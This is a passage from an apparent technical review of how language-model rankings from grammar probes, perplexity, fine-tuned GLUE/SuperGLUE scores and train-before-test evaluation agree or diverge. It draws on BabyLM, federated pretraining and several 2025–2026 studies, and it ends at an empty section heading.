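Models needed less pretraining text to learn syntax than meaning. Probes for parts of speech, phrases and dependencies reached 90% of their gain at about 10 million words, while probes for meaning were still improving slightly after 100 million. On BLiMP, almost all of the improvement on agreement came between 1 and 10 million words, but contrasts that involve question words and their distant gaps took up to 100 million. Even RoBERTa-base never properly learned the contrasts with quantifiers.

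In these curves, the models pretrained on 100 million words and on 30 billion get similar probe scores and differ by about 6 points on BLiMP, but they still differ clearly after fine-tuning on SuperGLUE. These results count against the simple claim that fine-tuning hides what a model learned in pretraining. If it did, the fine-tuned scores should level off first, because every model gets the same labels, which would make up for a poor start. Over this range of pretraining data, a researcher who relied on grammar probes would miss most of what the extra text had added.

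More text generally helps on all of the measures, and switching between them doesn't reverse the order here. How much it helps and when it stops helping differ by measure.

One of two explanations Zhang and colleagues offer is that SuperGLUE may depend on common sense, which takes more text to learn than grammar does. One of their ten edge-probing tasks, a set of pronoun puzzles that require common sense, supports this because its score rose significantly only between 1 and 30 billion words of pretraining text. That result is noisy, but it suggests that the late rise in scores depends more on the knowledge a test requires than on whether it involves fine-tuning.

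The other explanation is that a model can encode a feature long before it uses it. In earlier experiments, RoBERTa models learned to represent many linguistic features from little text, but needed far more before they relied on those features instead of superficial ones. The team expected codelength to show a similar delay, with information becoming easier to extract long after probe accuracy levelled off. They found no such delay, but warn that their codelengths mostly reflect how well the finished probe performs.

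The size of the gap is hard to interpret for three reasons. The team picked the five SuperGLUE tasks because they expected scores to vary at these scales. RoBERTa-base was also pretrained on news and web pages, so the step from 1 to 30 billion words changes the kind of text as well as the amount. The rescaling also makes a task with a small total gain look the same as one with a large gain.

### Many passes over a small corpus

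LTG-BERT seems to contradict the SuperGLUE curve. Samuel and colleagues pretrained it on only 100 million words, yet it scored about a point higher on MNLI than BERT-base usually does.

The first BabyLM challenge, held in 2023, produced similar results. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that BootBERT, pretrained on at most 100 million words, averaged 79 on a mix of GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks, the same as RoBERTa-base. The winner, ELC-BERT, averaged 78. BootBERT and ELC-BERT, both challenge entries, build on LTG-BERT.

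The most likely explanation is that these models trained for much longer. The small RoBERTa models had stopped early in pretraining, whereas ELC-BERT made over 450 passes through its corpus, so it processed about as many training samples as BERT from about 3% as much text. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues mention that when every version of Google's T5 trained for the same number of steps, about 500 million distinct words gave roughly the same downstream scores as 34 billion.

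So the SuperGLUE curve probably reflects longer pretraining as well as more text. Architecture matters too, and the BabyLM organisers credit LTG-BERT's design with a large part of the winners' success.

The BabyLM version of the tasks may also favour models trained on small corpora. The organisers dropped every example containing a word that appears fewer than twice in their 10-million-word corpus. This probably removed many questions about rarely mentioned people and things, which a model trained on a larger corpus should answer better. The filter also left RTE with 858 training examples and 99 test examples. At 60% accuracy, 99 examples give a standard error of about 5 points, so ELC-BERT's score of 64 against RoBERTa-base's 61 on RTE is very weak evidence of a real difference.

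BabyLM also tested whether models use the linguistic features they encode. In the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), the fine-tuning examples fit two rules. For instance, every sentence labeled 1 might contain both an adjective and the word "the", and every sentence labeled 0 might contain neither. Each test sentence contains only one of the two, so the model's labels show which rule it learned. A score of 1 means the model always followed the linguistic rule (the adjective), and −1 means it always followed the superficial one (the word "the").

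RoBERTa-base averaged −0.37 over six such tasks, and ELC-BERT averaged 0.10. Apparently a model can at least sometimes come to rely on linguistic features without training on billions of words. But ELC-BERT's scores varied widely across the six tasks, from −0.53 to 0.97.

### BLiMP against GLUE in the BabyLM results

BabyLM is useful for comparing rankings because teams pretrained their models in very different ways and the organisers scored them all on the same tests. The table gives averages for the leading systems and the best baselines. The GLUE column includes some SuperGLUE tasks.

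| System | Word limit | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BootBERT | 100 million | 86 | 79 |
| Contextualizer | 100 million | 86 | 73 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million | 85 | 78 |
| McGill-BERT | 100 million | 84 | 72 |
| ELC-BERT, small corpus | 10 million | 80 | 74 |
| McGill-BERT, open track | 100 million | 80 | 68 |
| MLSM | 10 million | 79 | 71 |
| BabyStories | 100 million | 78 | 61 |
| OPT baseline | 100 million | 75 | 70 |
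| OPT baseline, small corpus | 10 million | 63 | 62 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.81. That is too high to be a coincidence with ten pairs of scores, so some of the same things in pretraining evidently raise both BLiMP and GLUE scores. But much of the agreement comes from differences between strong and weak systems. Contextualizer and BootBERT tie on BLiMP but are six points apart on GLUE, and the ELC-BERT model trained on only 10 million words beats Contextualizer on GLUE despite scoring six points lower on BLiMP.

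Some changes to pretraining improved grammar scores more than fine-tuned scores. One entry, Baby's CoThought, used GPT-3.5 to rewrite unrelated sentences from the corpus as coherent paragraphs. This improved BLiMP results but made no significant difference on GLUE and SuperGLUE. In the BabyBERTa+ study, a small model kept getting better at grammar over many passes through its corpus, without a matching improvement on downstream tasks. A researcher who used only GLUE would have concluded that neither change taught the model much.

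Comparing GLUE scores with and without fine-tuning would be even more informative, but it isn't possible with models this small. When Warstadt and colleagues tried GLUE and SuperGLUE without fine-tuning, their baselines scored at or below chance. They therefore kept fine-tuning, and still regard the result as a measure of the model's own abilities, though a "more confounded" one than BLiMP.

In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, the organisers, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), concluded that models pretrained on so little text can't reliably learn a task from a prompt. Instead, they reduced the computation needed for fine-tuning by cutting the larger training sets to 10,000 examples. Fine-tuning on different random samples of that size ranked existing open models in the same order. This makes it less likely that the choice of examples decides a ranking, although the full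 training set could still give a different order.

In 2025, some entries matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, but every entry fell short of it on GLUE. This looks much like the RoBERTa experiments, where BLiMP scores approached their limit sooner than GLUE scores. The 2025 rules may have contributed by limiting models in the 100-million-word tracks to processing a billion words, counting repeats. This limit prevented the hundreds of passes that had helped ELC-BERT.

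### Layers that fail a probe can still help fine-tuning

The same disagreement appears within a single model. *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (Tamkin, Singh and colleagues, 2020) compared probe results for each layer of BERT-base with how much that layer's weights help in fine-tuning.

To measure how much each layer's pretrained weights help, they kept the word vectors and the first k layers, replaced the weights of all later layers with random ones, and fine-tuned the whole model, for every k from 0 to 12. If accuracy rises a lot when k goes from 3 to 4, the pretrained weights of layer 4 are useful. Randomizing layers instead of removing them keeps the network the same size, and fine-tuning the whole model instead of freezing layers lets every weight adapt.

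They did this for SST-2, QNLI and CoLA, with 500, 5,000 and 50,000 labelled examples (CoLA has fewer than 50,000). For comparison, they trained a linear probe for the same task on the average vector from each layer of the frozen model.

The probes were near chance in the first six layers on all three tasks. But keeping those six layers and randomising the rest produced large gains over a fully randomised encoder. The early layers do processing that fine-tuning can build on, even though a linear probe can't read the answer from them.

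The SST-2 result is surprising, because single words often show whether a review is favourable and a probe on the early layers should detect some of them. If Tamkin and colleagues undertrained their probes, the real gap between the two measures is smaller than it looks.

The comparison depended on the amount of labelled data. With large training sets, the early layers mattered most, probably because the model could learn substitutes for the later ones. With 500 examples, the gain from each layer matched the probe's accuracy much more closely. Fine-tuning on few examples allows fewer updates before the model overfits, so the result depends more on what the pretrained layers already compute. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may lie between probing and training on enough data to overwrite the pretrained weights.

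This is consistent with the SuperGLUE results, even though several of those tasks have few labels. The probes in the RoBERTa experiments tested grammar, whereas these probes tested the fine-tuning task itself. Fewer labels seem to bring a fine-tuned score closer to a probe score for the same task, but there is no reason to expect them to bring an RTE score closer to a probe score for parts of speech.

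Which layers mattered also depended on the task. With 5,000 examples, almost all of the gain on QNLI came from the first four layers. Randomising the middle layers hurt SST-2 most, and the benefit on CoLA was spread more evenly across layers. There is therefore no single right layer to probe to predict GLUE scores in general.

Tamkin and colleagues put all of BERT's pretrained layers in a random order before fine-tuning. On average, the reordered models did little better than a network with randomly initialized layers. If pretraining merely made a network easier to train by giving each layer well-behaved starting weights, the order should hardly have mattered. The benefit must come largely from how the layers work together.

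### Twenty-seven models with almost the same GLUE score

*Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* makes the strongest recent case against fine-tuned scores. In federated pretraining, many participants train a common model on their own private text and share only the model updates. The researchers asked how to tell which of several such models is best.

The comparison covered 26 federated models and one trained in the ordinary way. All of them had the same 16-million-parameter architecture, a much smaller version of GPT-2, and trained on the same text of about 105 million tokens. On held-out text, the ordinary model had a perplexity of 89 and the federated ones ranged from 216 to 384, so the models clearly differed in how well they predicted words.

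Fine-tuning all the weights on GLUE almost erased those differences. The 27 models scored between 50.0 and 53.1, while five models with random weights scored between 50.9 and 52.6. Averaging the individual scores gives 52.2 for the pretrained models and 52.0 for the random ones. The ordinary model, by far the best at predicting words, scored 51.9.

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning can hide the quality of pretraining and that perplexity on the GLUE text, measured without training on it, is a more faithful measure. They base this on correlations with perplexity on held-out pretraining text. Lower perplexity is better and higher GLUE scores are better, so if the measures agree, held-out perplexity should correlate negatively with GLUE scores and positively with perplexity on the GLUE text.

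| Compared with held-out perplexity | Spearman correlation | Sign that would mean agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on GLUE text, no further training | +0.93 | + |
| Perplexity on GLUE text after further pretraining on it | −0.14 | + |
| GLUE, all weights fine-tuned | −0.25 | − |
| GLUE, only the head trained | +0.38 | − |
| GLUE, 10% of training examples | −0.21 | − |
| GLUE, 1% of training examples | −0.30 | − |
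| GLUE, 0.1% of training examples | 0.00 | − |

When only the head was trained, models that were worse at predicting words tended to score higher. The paper singles out this fine-tuning method as having the highest correlation (Pearson +0.42), although the sign is the opposite of what it should be. Full fine-tuning has the expected sign, but its correlation of −0.25 is well within what chance could produce with 27 models.

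The last three rows cover only five models each, so their correlations are almost meaningless. The smallest training sets are also tiny, with only about four examples in 0.1% of MRPC. At that size, one model scored 0 and another 79.4, about the score for calling every pair a paraphrase. Differences this large can dominate the overall GLUE score.

The correlation of 0.93 is high partly because both figures measure how well a model predicts the next token, on two different collections of text. It is still useful evidence that models rank in a similar order on both collections. But it can't show that perplexity is a better measure of what a model knows, because the researchers had already chosen perplexity as the standard. They acknowledge that other definitions of quality could lead to other conclusions.

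Another, simpler explanation for the flat GLUE scores is that these models had learned little that helps on GLUE tasks, so there was little for fine-tuning to mask. After full fine-tuning, they scored about 61% on MNLI, almost the same as the random ones at 60%, and about 51% on RTE, which is close to guessing. With only the head trained, MNLI accuracy was mostly about 37%, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common label.

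Results from larger models in the same study are inconclusive. The researchers pretrained four GPT-style models with 16 to 124 million parameters on books, and the models scored between 51.6 and 52.6 after fine-tuning. OpenAI's original GPT, which the researchers were trying to imitate, scored 72.8 on GLUE in 2018. The 124-million-parameter model did no better than a small random one, so it probably had too little pretraining, or something went wrong in fine-tuning.

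Pretraining did affect two of the federated models, and poor pretraining was apparently worse for them than none. These models had the lowest GLUE scores, 50.0 and 50.7, and perplexities of 309 and 343. Both scored 0 on CoLA and under 58% on MNLI, lower than any of the random models, even though they trained on the full MNLI training set. Perplexity would not have identified these two models, because the best MNLI score in the group, 63.5%, came from a model with a perplexity of 325.

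Without the random baseline, readers could have mistaken a score of 53 for evidence that pretraining had taught the model something. But the study gives little reason to think that fine-tuning would hide differences between models that score well above the baseline, as those in the RoBERTa and BabyLM comparisons do.

### Perplexity can point the wrong way

Perplexity also predicts fine-tuned scores poorly in a study of much stronger models. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, trained 50 versions of a billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each. The versions differed in training objective, mixture of sources and how the team filtered or labelled the text.

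They fine-tuned all 50 models on datasets for commonsense reasoning (including BoolQ from SuperGLUE), for answering questions using retrieved text and for answering questions from memory. They then checked, across all 1,225 pairs of models, how often a test done before fine-tuning picked the model that did better afterwards. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Test before fine-tuning | Commonsense reasoning | Questions with retrieved text | Questions from memory |
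|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary next-word perplexity | 33.2% | 38.0% | 35.4% |
| Perplexity on missing spans of text | 70.3% | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| Prompting, commonsense reasoning | 57.3% | 56.9% | 52.5% |
| Prompting, questions with retrieved text | 69.6% | 76.6% | 70.4% |
| Prompting, questions from memory | 43.7% | 44.7% | 46.7% |

Ordinary perplexity did worse than guessing at predicting which of two models would score higher after fine-tuning. Always picking the model with the higher perplexity would have been right about two thirds of the time. Perplexity's accuracy fell as the difference between the fine-tuned models grew.

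The mix of training objectives may explain much of this. Some versions learned to predict the next word, some learned to fill in missing spans, and some did both. A model trained mostly to fill in spans should do badly on next-word perplexity, but earlier work had found that this kind of pretraining helps with fine-tuning. If so, the perplexity ranking partly reflects each model's training objective. Zeng and colleagues also cite studies in which perplexity does track fine-tuned performance when models differ in size.

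This explanation can't be applied directly to the federated models, which all shared one objective. But the study weakens the assumption that when perplexity and a fine-tuned score disagree, the fine-tuned score must be the faulty measure. Ordinary perplexity did not predict the fine-tuned results well, but other tests of the same pretrained models predicted them fairly well, so fine-tuning had preserved real differences between the models.

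A model's prompted score wasn't always the best predictor of its fine-tuned score on the same kind of task. For questions answered from memory, prompted scores predicted fine-tuned scores slightly worse than guessing. Prompted scores on questions with retrieved text predicted those fine-tuned scores better, perhaps because they reflect a more general ability to use information in a prompt.

A classifier that combined all five tests was right 73% to 75% of the time. It was right for about 90% of the pairs with the largest differences after fine-tuning, and close to chance for the pairs with the smallest. The best of the 50 models was always among the classifier's top eight, so it can narrow down a list of models, but it can't reliably choose between two that perform similarly after fine-tuning.

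### Predicting GLUE scores from probes

*Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022) gives more direct evidence that probes and GLUE agree. In it, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz tried to predict fine-tuned scores on six GLUE tasks from probe accuracies alone.

They started with five pretrained models: RoBERTa, its multilingual version XLM-RoBERTa, ALBERT, DeBERTa and XLNet. To get more variety, they damaged all but XLNet by training them further on scrambled Wikipedia text for 500 to 6,000 steps. This gave 25 models. They ran seven probing tasks from SentEval, such as detecting tense, counting subjects or noticing swapped words, on each of a model's 12 layers, which gave 84 probe accuracies per model.

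A linear regression then predicted the fine-tuned score from some of those accuracies:

predicted score = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

Here each s is one probing task's accuracy at one layer, and the regression finds the weights w and the constant b. The researchers compared the prediction error with the error from using random numbers in place of the probe accuracies. With the best three probes for each task, the error was lower by these amounts:

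| Fine-tuned task | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| QNLI | 81% |
| QQP | 77% |
| CoLA | 76% |
| SST-2 | 73% |
| MRPC | 48% |
| RTE | 42% |

These figures are almost certainly too optimistic. The researchers tried all 95,284 combinations of three probes from a set of 84 and reported the best, but they didn't allow the same number of attempts for the random baseline. With only 25 models, some combinations will fit well by luck, which is also the problem with reporting the best of many prompts.

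A fairer test uses the results from all 12 layers on a single probing task, without searching for the best layers. This still reduced the prediction error by 38% to 43% on average, depending on the probing task. It worked much less well for RTE, where five of the seven probing tasks reduced the error by less than 7% and another made the prediction worse. RTE scores are noisy, which limits how accurately any method can predict them.

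The 25 models also come from only five originals, which limits their variety. Damaged copies of the same model could appear in both the data used to fit the regression and the data used to test it. Zhu and colleagues checked for this by trying to identify a model's origin from its probe scores, and got at most 8% right. It is hard to tell whether this low accuracy is reassuring, because always answering "RoBERTa" would have been right 24% of the time. On QQP, RoBERTa and its damaged copies scored above 90% while most other models scored around 80%, so a probe that only separated RoBERTa from the rest would have predicted the scores well.

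Even with these problems, the results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning erases everything a probe can measure. They also have a practical use, because probing took far less computing time. Fine-tuning on the six tasks took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, while the probes took less than an hour on a graphics processor and a little over an hour on an ordinary one.

### When the measures agree

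Agreement depends on which models are in the comparison, how far apart they are and what the tests ask.

| Comparison | Do the measures agree? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Similar models pretrained on very different amounts of text | Mostly on the order, but grammar scores level off near 100 million words while SuperGLUE scores keep rising | Zhang and colleagues |
| Small models with clearly different overall quality | BLiMP and GLUE give similar orders | Warstadt and colleagues |
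| Small models with nearly equal BLiMP scores | GLUE can still separate them by several points | Warstadt and colleagues |
| Layers of one model, few task labels | A probe for the task and the gain from fine-tuning look similar | Tamkin and colleagues |
| Layers of one model, many task labels | Early layers help a lot even where the probe is near chance | Tamkin and colleagues |
| Models that barely beat random weights on GLUE | Fine-tuned scores don't reliably follow perplexity | *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* |
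| Models of one size with different training objectives or data | Ordinary perplexity tends to give the wrong order, while some other tests do much better than guessing | Zeng and colleagues |
| Different model families and damaged copies of them | Probes predict most GLUE scores fairly well, but RTE poorly | Zhu and colleagues |

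## Should every model be fine-tuned before models are compared?

Researchers now usually compare large language models by direct evaluation, which means testing each model as released, without training it on any of the benchmark's examples. This avoids the fine-tuning on labelled examples that makes a GLUE score hard to interpret. But if one model was trained on similar questions and another wasn't, direct evaluation doesn't separate the models' knowledge from their preparation for the test. Some researchers therefore argue for giving every model the same task training before the test.

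### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses "training on the test task" to mean any training that draws on knowledge of how people will evaluate the model. For example, Qwen's developers mixed instruction data into the pretraining text, StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining text to look more like question answering, and Google chose the mixture of text for Gemma partly by its effect on benchmark scores. These practices differ from leakage, where the test questions themselves end up in the training text, and they aren't cheating. But they give models different amounts of task familiarity, which is how much a model has already seen of a task's format and typical questions.

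To measure the effect, the team tested 56 base models, meaning models without later training to follow instructions or chat. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The benchmarks were MMLU, the broad knowledge exam, and GSM8K, the school-level word problems. Developers began to report the practices above in late 2023, so the team compared models trained before and after November 2023. Models with more pretraining compute do better in any case, so they fitted this equation:

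A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, r is the score from guessing, and c marks the point where models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute.

That advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The team then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models gained much more than the newer ones, and the difference shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero.

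Even this much fine-tuning didn't erase the differences between models. Models with more pretraining compute still scored higher, and the equation explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores after fine-tuning, compared with 94% before.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also checked that the method removes an advantage they had created. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data, and the copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When they fine-tuned both the copies and the originals further, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

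### Knowing the answer and choosing a letter

The study's most convincing evidence comes from changing the format of the questions. MMLU normally lists four answers and asks for a letter. In a cloze evaluation, the model sees only the question, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. With this format, the newer models' lead on MMLU almost disappeared. The benchmarks ARC and HellaSwag normally use the cloze format, and newer and older models did about equally well on them. When the team turned them into multiple-choice tests, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag.

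So at equal compute, the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but don't seem to have known more of the material in MMLU. There is no such test for GSM8K, and fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems could teach a model some mathematics as well as the format. The older models may have learned in fine-tuning what the newer ones had already learned in pretraining, in which case equal scores afterwards would hide a difference in what the models knew before fine-tuning.

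The qualification "at equal compute" also matters. Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B after adjustment because their developers spent similar amounts of computation on them. A newer model could still be much better than an older one of the same size.

The adjustment worked less well on some harder benchmarks. On MMLU Pro, it reduced the newer models' lead only from 3.6 points to 2.4. MMLU Pro questions have ten options, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. When the team removed six wrong options from each question, the adjustment reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer statistically significant. Preparing models equally evidently requires training data that resembles the test fairly closely.

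### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Task familiarity also affects claims about emergence, the apparent jump in an ability once models reach a certain size. Without task training, the older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at around 10²² operations of pretraining compute, about the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After training on 64,000 task examples, they began to do so at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the scale of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model.

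The smaller models scored above chance after a modest amount of fine-tuning, so their earlier failure was poor evidence that they lacked relevant knowledge. Hu and Frank's work on task demands similarly found that a difficult format hides more of a small model's ability than a large one's. But here the researchers removed the difficulty by training on labelled data, so some of the improvement may be new learning.

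Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can detect or forbid training on the test task. They compare it to altitude training, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban it, and other athletes took it up.

### Kendall's tau on four models

If unequal preparation distorts direct evaluation, then equal preparation should make different benchmarks agree more about which models are better. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this prediction. (This is a different Zhang from the one who led the RoBERTa experiments on amounts of text.) They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that counts pairs of models:

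τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Suppose one benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C. Of the six possible pairs, the benchmarks order four the same way and disagree on two (A and B, C and D), so Kendall's τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Spearman's correlation for the same rankings is 0.6, which is why a Kendall value can look low next to the Spearman values for BabyLM.

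If there are no ties, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's tau.

### Sixty-one models on 24 benchmarks

The study covers 61 models from six families, including base models and models trained to follow instructions. Its 24 benchmarks include seven of the nine GLUE tasks, all except STS-B and WNLI, along with tests of common sense, science, mathematics and medicine. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, training small adapters instead of all the weights. They made five passes over at most 50,000 examples, tried three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. This procedure, which they call train-before-test, produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

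Average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 under direct evaluation to 0.76 when every model was fine-tuned first. This means that, on average, two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model comparisons, up from about 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Within the language-understanding group (the GLUE tasks, WiC and a harder entailment test), it rose from 0.54 to 0.75. For the seven GLUE tasks alone, the average of the published correlations rose from 0.54 to 0.73.

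The table shows how well each GLUE task agrees, on average, with the other 23 benchmarks.

| Task | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples in the prompt | Train-before-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| QQP | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| QNLI | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| RTE | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| CoLA | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| MRPC | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| SST-2 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

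Five solved examples in the prompt closed a good part of the gap on most tasks and raised average agreement across all 24 benchmarks to 0.61. Fine-tuning added very little to this on SST-2 but made a large difference on MRPC. This may be because the model has to learn how loosely MRPC uses the word "paraphrase".

Some of the disagreement under direct evaluation could be noise, since many small models score so close to chance that their order means little. When Zhang and colleagues counted differences that weren't statistically significant as ties, agreement under direct evaluation rose to 0.58, still well below the 0.77 for train-before-test.

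### Does fine-tuning create the agreement?

Critics could say that the rankings might agree because some models respond better to this fine-tuning recipe, whatever the task and whatever they learned in pretraining.

Zhang and colleagues answer this by measuring perplexity before any fine-tuning. They used Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange questions and scientific abstracts from 2025, all written after every model in the study had been released. For the base models, the perplexity ranking agreed well with the benchmark ranking after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. Because no task labels had affected the perplexities, the researchers conclude that the rankings reflect potential the models had before fine-tuning.

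For models already trained to follow instructions, the figure was only 0.51. This isn't surprising, because instruction training tends to improve benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

A single factor explained 70% of the variation in scores across models and benchmarks under direct evaluation, and 86% after fine-tuning. Models with more pretraining compute scored higher on this factor.

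This is good evidence that fine-tuning does not generally erase what pretraining did, because a measurement of the model before fine-tuning predicts the fine-tuned result on tasks as different as entailment and medical questions. It is much weaker evidence that fine-tuned scores can detect the smaller differences that people often want to know about.

### How much of the agreement is size?

The largest models in the study have 14 billion parameters, about 200 times as many as the smallest, which have 70 million. Almost any reasonable test would rank those models in the same order, so a set with many such easy comparisons will produce high agreement. Zhang and colleagues also report results from comparing only models of similar size.

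| Parameters, in billions | Direct evaluation | Train-before-test |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Fine-tuning improved agreement between benchmarks in every size group, but only to 0.28 for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At that level, two benchmarks agree on about 64% of model pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Zhang and colleagues expected lower agreement within size groups because models mainly differ in pretraining compute, and grouping them by size removes most of that difference. But someone choosing between two encoders of the same size already knows that compute matters and wants to know how the models differ in other ways.

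The results within model families fit this explanation. The eight Pythia models saw the same amount of text and differ mainly in size, and fine-tuning raised agreement on their ranking from 0.25 to 0.88. The Yi models had similar amounts of pretraining compute, and agreement on their ranking rose only from 0.25 to 0.30. Train-before-test evidently recovers an order based on size that direct evaluation obscured.

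Model size probably also explains why perplexity predicts performance after fine-tuning so well here and so badly in the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, whose models were all the same size. Larger models usually have lower perplexity and do better after fine-tuning, which produces a strong correlation in a group of models of different sizes.

Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which of two models of equal size would do better after fine-tuning. It was nearly as accurate on kinds of task they hadn't trained it on, which gives some support for a shared factor. Models of the same size may have strengths that carry over between tasks, even if next-word perplexity doesn't reveal them.

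### Rankings can agree and still be wrong

Ranking models by their number of parameters would give exactly the same order on every benchmark, with a τ of 1, but it would not show what any of the models had learned. Agreement between benchmarks is a good sign only if the shared ranking reflects what people want to measure.

Benchmarks can agree because the same shortcut works on each of them. A model that quickly learns to use word overlap could do well on both MNLI and RTE after fine-tuning. Train-before-test wouldn't expose this, because the training and test examples come from the same source. The hundred BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned had nearly identical MNLI scores but very different results on HANS. A shared shortcut is a less plausible explanation for the agreement between mathematics and medicine, which rose from 0.59 to 0.77.

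Zhang and colleagues' main result applies to benchmarks where fine-tuning helps most models. They dropped five benchmarks because more than 20% of the models, mostly the smallest ones, didn't improve after fine-tuning. The order of the small models after training would have been largely accidental there, so including those benchmarks would probably have lowered the figure for train-before-test. They also dropped PAWS, the test with swapped words from the scrambling experiments, because its ranking under direct evaluation correlated negatively with those of 23 other benchmarks, which they blamed on an unusual prompt. Leaving PAWS out made direct evaluation look better, so the selection didn't consistently favour one method.

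### Small models with different pretraining

These results seem to conflict with those for the federated models of 16 million parameters, which scored almost the same on GLUE after fine-tuning as random weights did. Those models are smaller than any that Zhang and colleagues tested, and they had apparently learned very little that helps on GLUE. A test of potential can't distinguish between models that have almost no potential. The harder case is a group of small models that clearly benefited from pretraining but were pretrained on different text.

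Roque and Velasco (2025), in *Beyond Repetition*, studied such a group. They pretrained models of 124 and 256 million parameters on about two billion tokens of web text. They trained one version on the text twice, and the other three on the original once and a simplified copy once, with the copy placed before the original, after it or mixed in with it. They then fine-tuned the models on BoolQ, MNLI, MRPC, QQP and RTE, partly to see whether more labelled examples would reduce the effect of these pretraining differences.

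The full training sets had at most 10,000 examples per task, and the tiny ones had about 600 to 2,500. The table gives differences in average score, in points.

| Labelled data | Best minus worst version, 124 million | Best minus worst version, 256 million | Larger minus smaller model, both reading the text twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Small | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Full | 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

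More labels reduced the differences between the versions only slightly, but increased the larger model's lead from 0.6 points to 3.0. So fine-tuning on more data can make size matter more relative to pretraining data, though it doesn't make all models alike. This may help explain why size is so prominent in the train-before-test rankings. The evidence is limited because Roque and Velasco pretrained each version only once.

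Tests without fine-tuning sometimes showed much larger differences. On entity tracking, one of the smaller models scored 22.4 and another 36.9, but after full fine-tuning their averages were 70.9 and 71.1. A fine-tuned average can therefore hide a difference that may matter for a particular use. The larger gap doesn't make the test without fine-tuning more accurate, though. The version with the highest entity-tracking score had the lowest BLiMP score, and among the larger models entity-tracking scores ranged over only about five points.

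*CLASS-IT* (2025) reports a similar contrast among small BabyLM models with and without instruction training. After fine-tuning on GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks, the models' scores differed little and inconsistently. Without fine-tuning, their relative scores looked very different, partly because of large gaps on tests that compare a model's probabilities with human data.

### Which training data counts as fair?

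If every model gets the same training before the comparison, researchers have to choose that training. This is easy for GLUE because each task comes with its own training set. Many newer benchmarks have no training set, so researchers have to find similar data.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, show how much the choice of fine-tuning data can matter. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by over 16 points depending on the dataset. Even if every model trains on the same examples, those examples could suit one model better than another.

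Test-time alignment is an alternative that needs only one labelled example. In the first stage, the model writes many solutions to one question, and reinforcement learning rewards those that reach the right answer. This mainly teaches the format. In the second stage, the model practises on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers. It writes 32 solutions to each, and the most common answer counts as correct. If 14 of the 32 solutions end in "12" and the rest give scattered answers, training rewards the 14.

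Accuracy on MATH500 varied by less than one point depending on which labelled example was used. Wang and Heckel trained the models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half to check whether they were just adapting to the test questions. Scores on the two halves were almost the same.

Majority voting can fail badly when a model skips the first stage. On a medical benchmark, one such model diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers, because matching its own majority answer was enough to earn the reward. GLUE tasks, with only two or three possible labels, would carry the same risk.

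### A 27-point gap that nearly disappears

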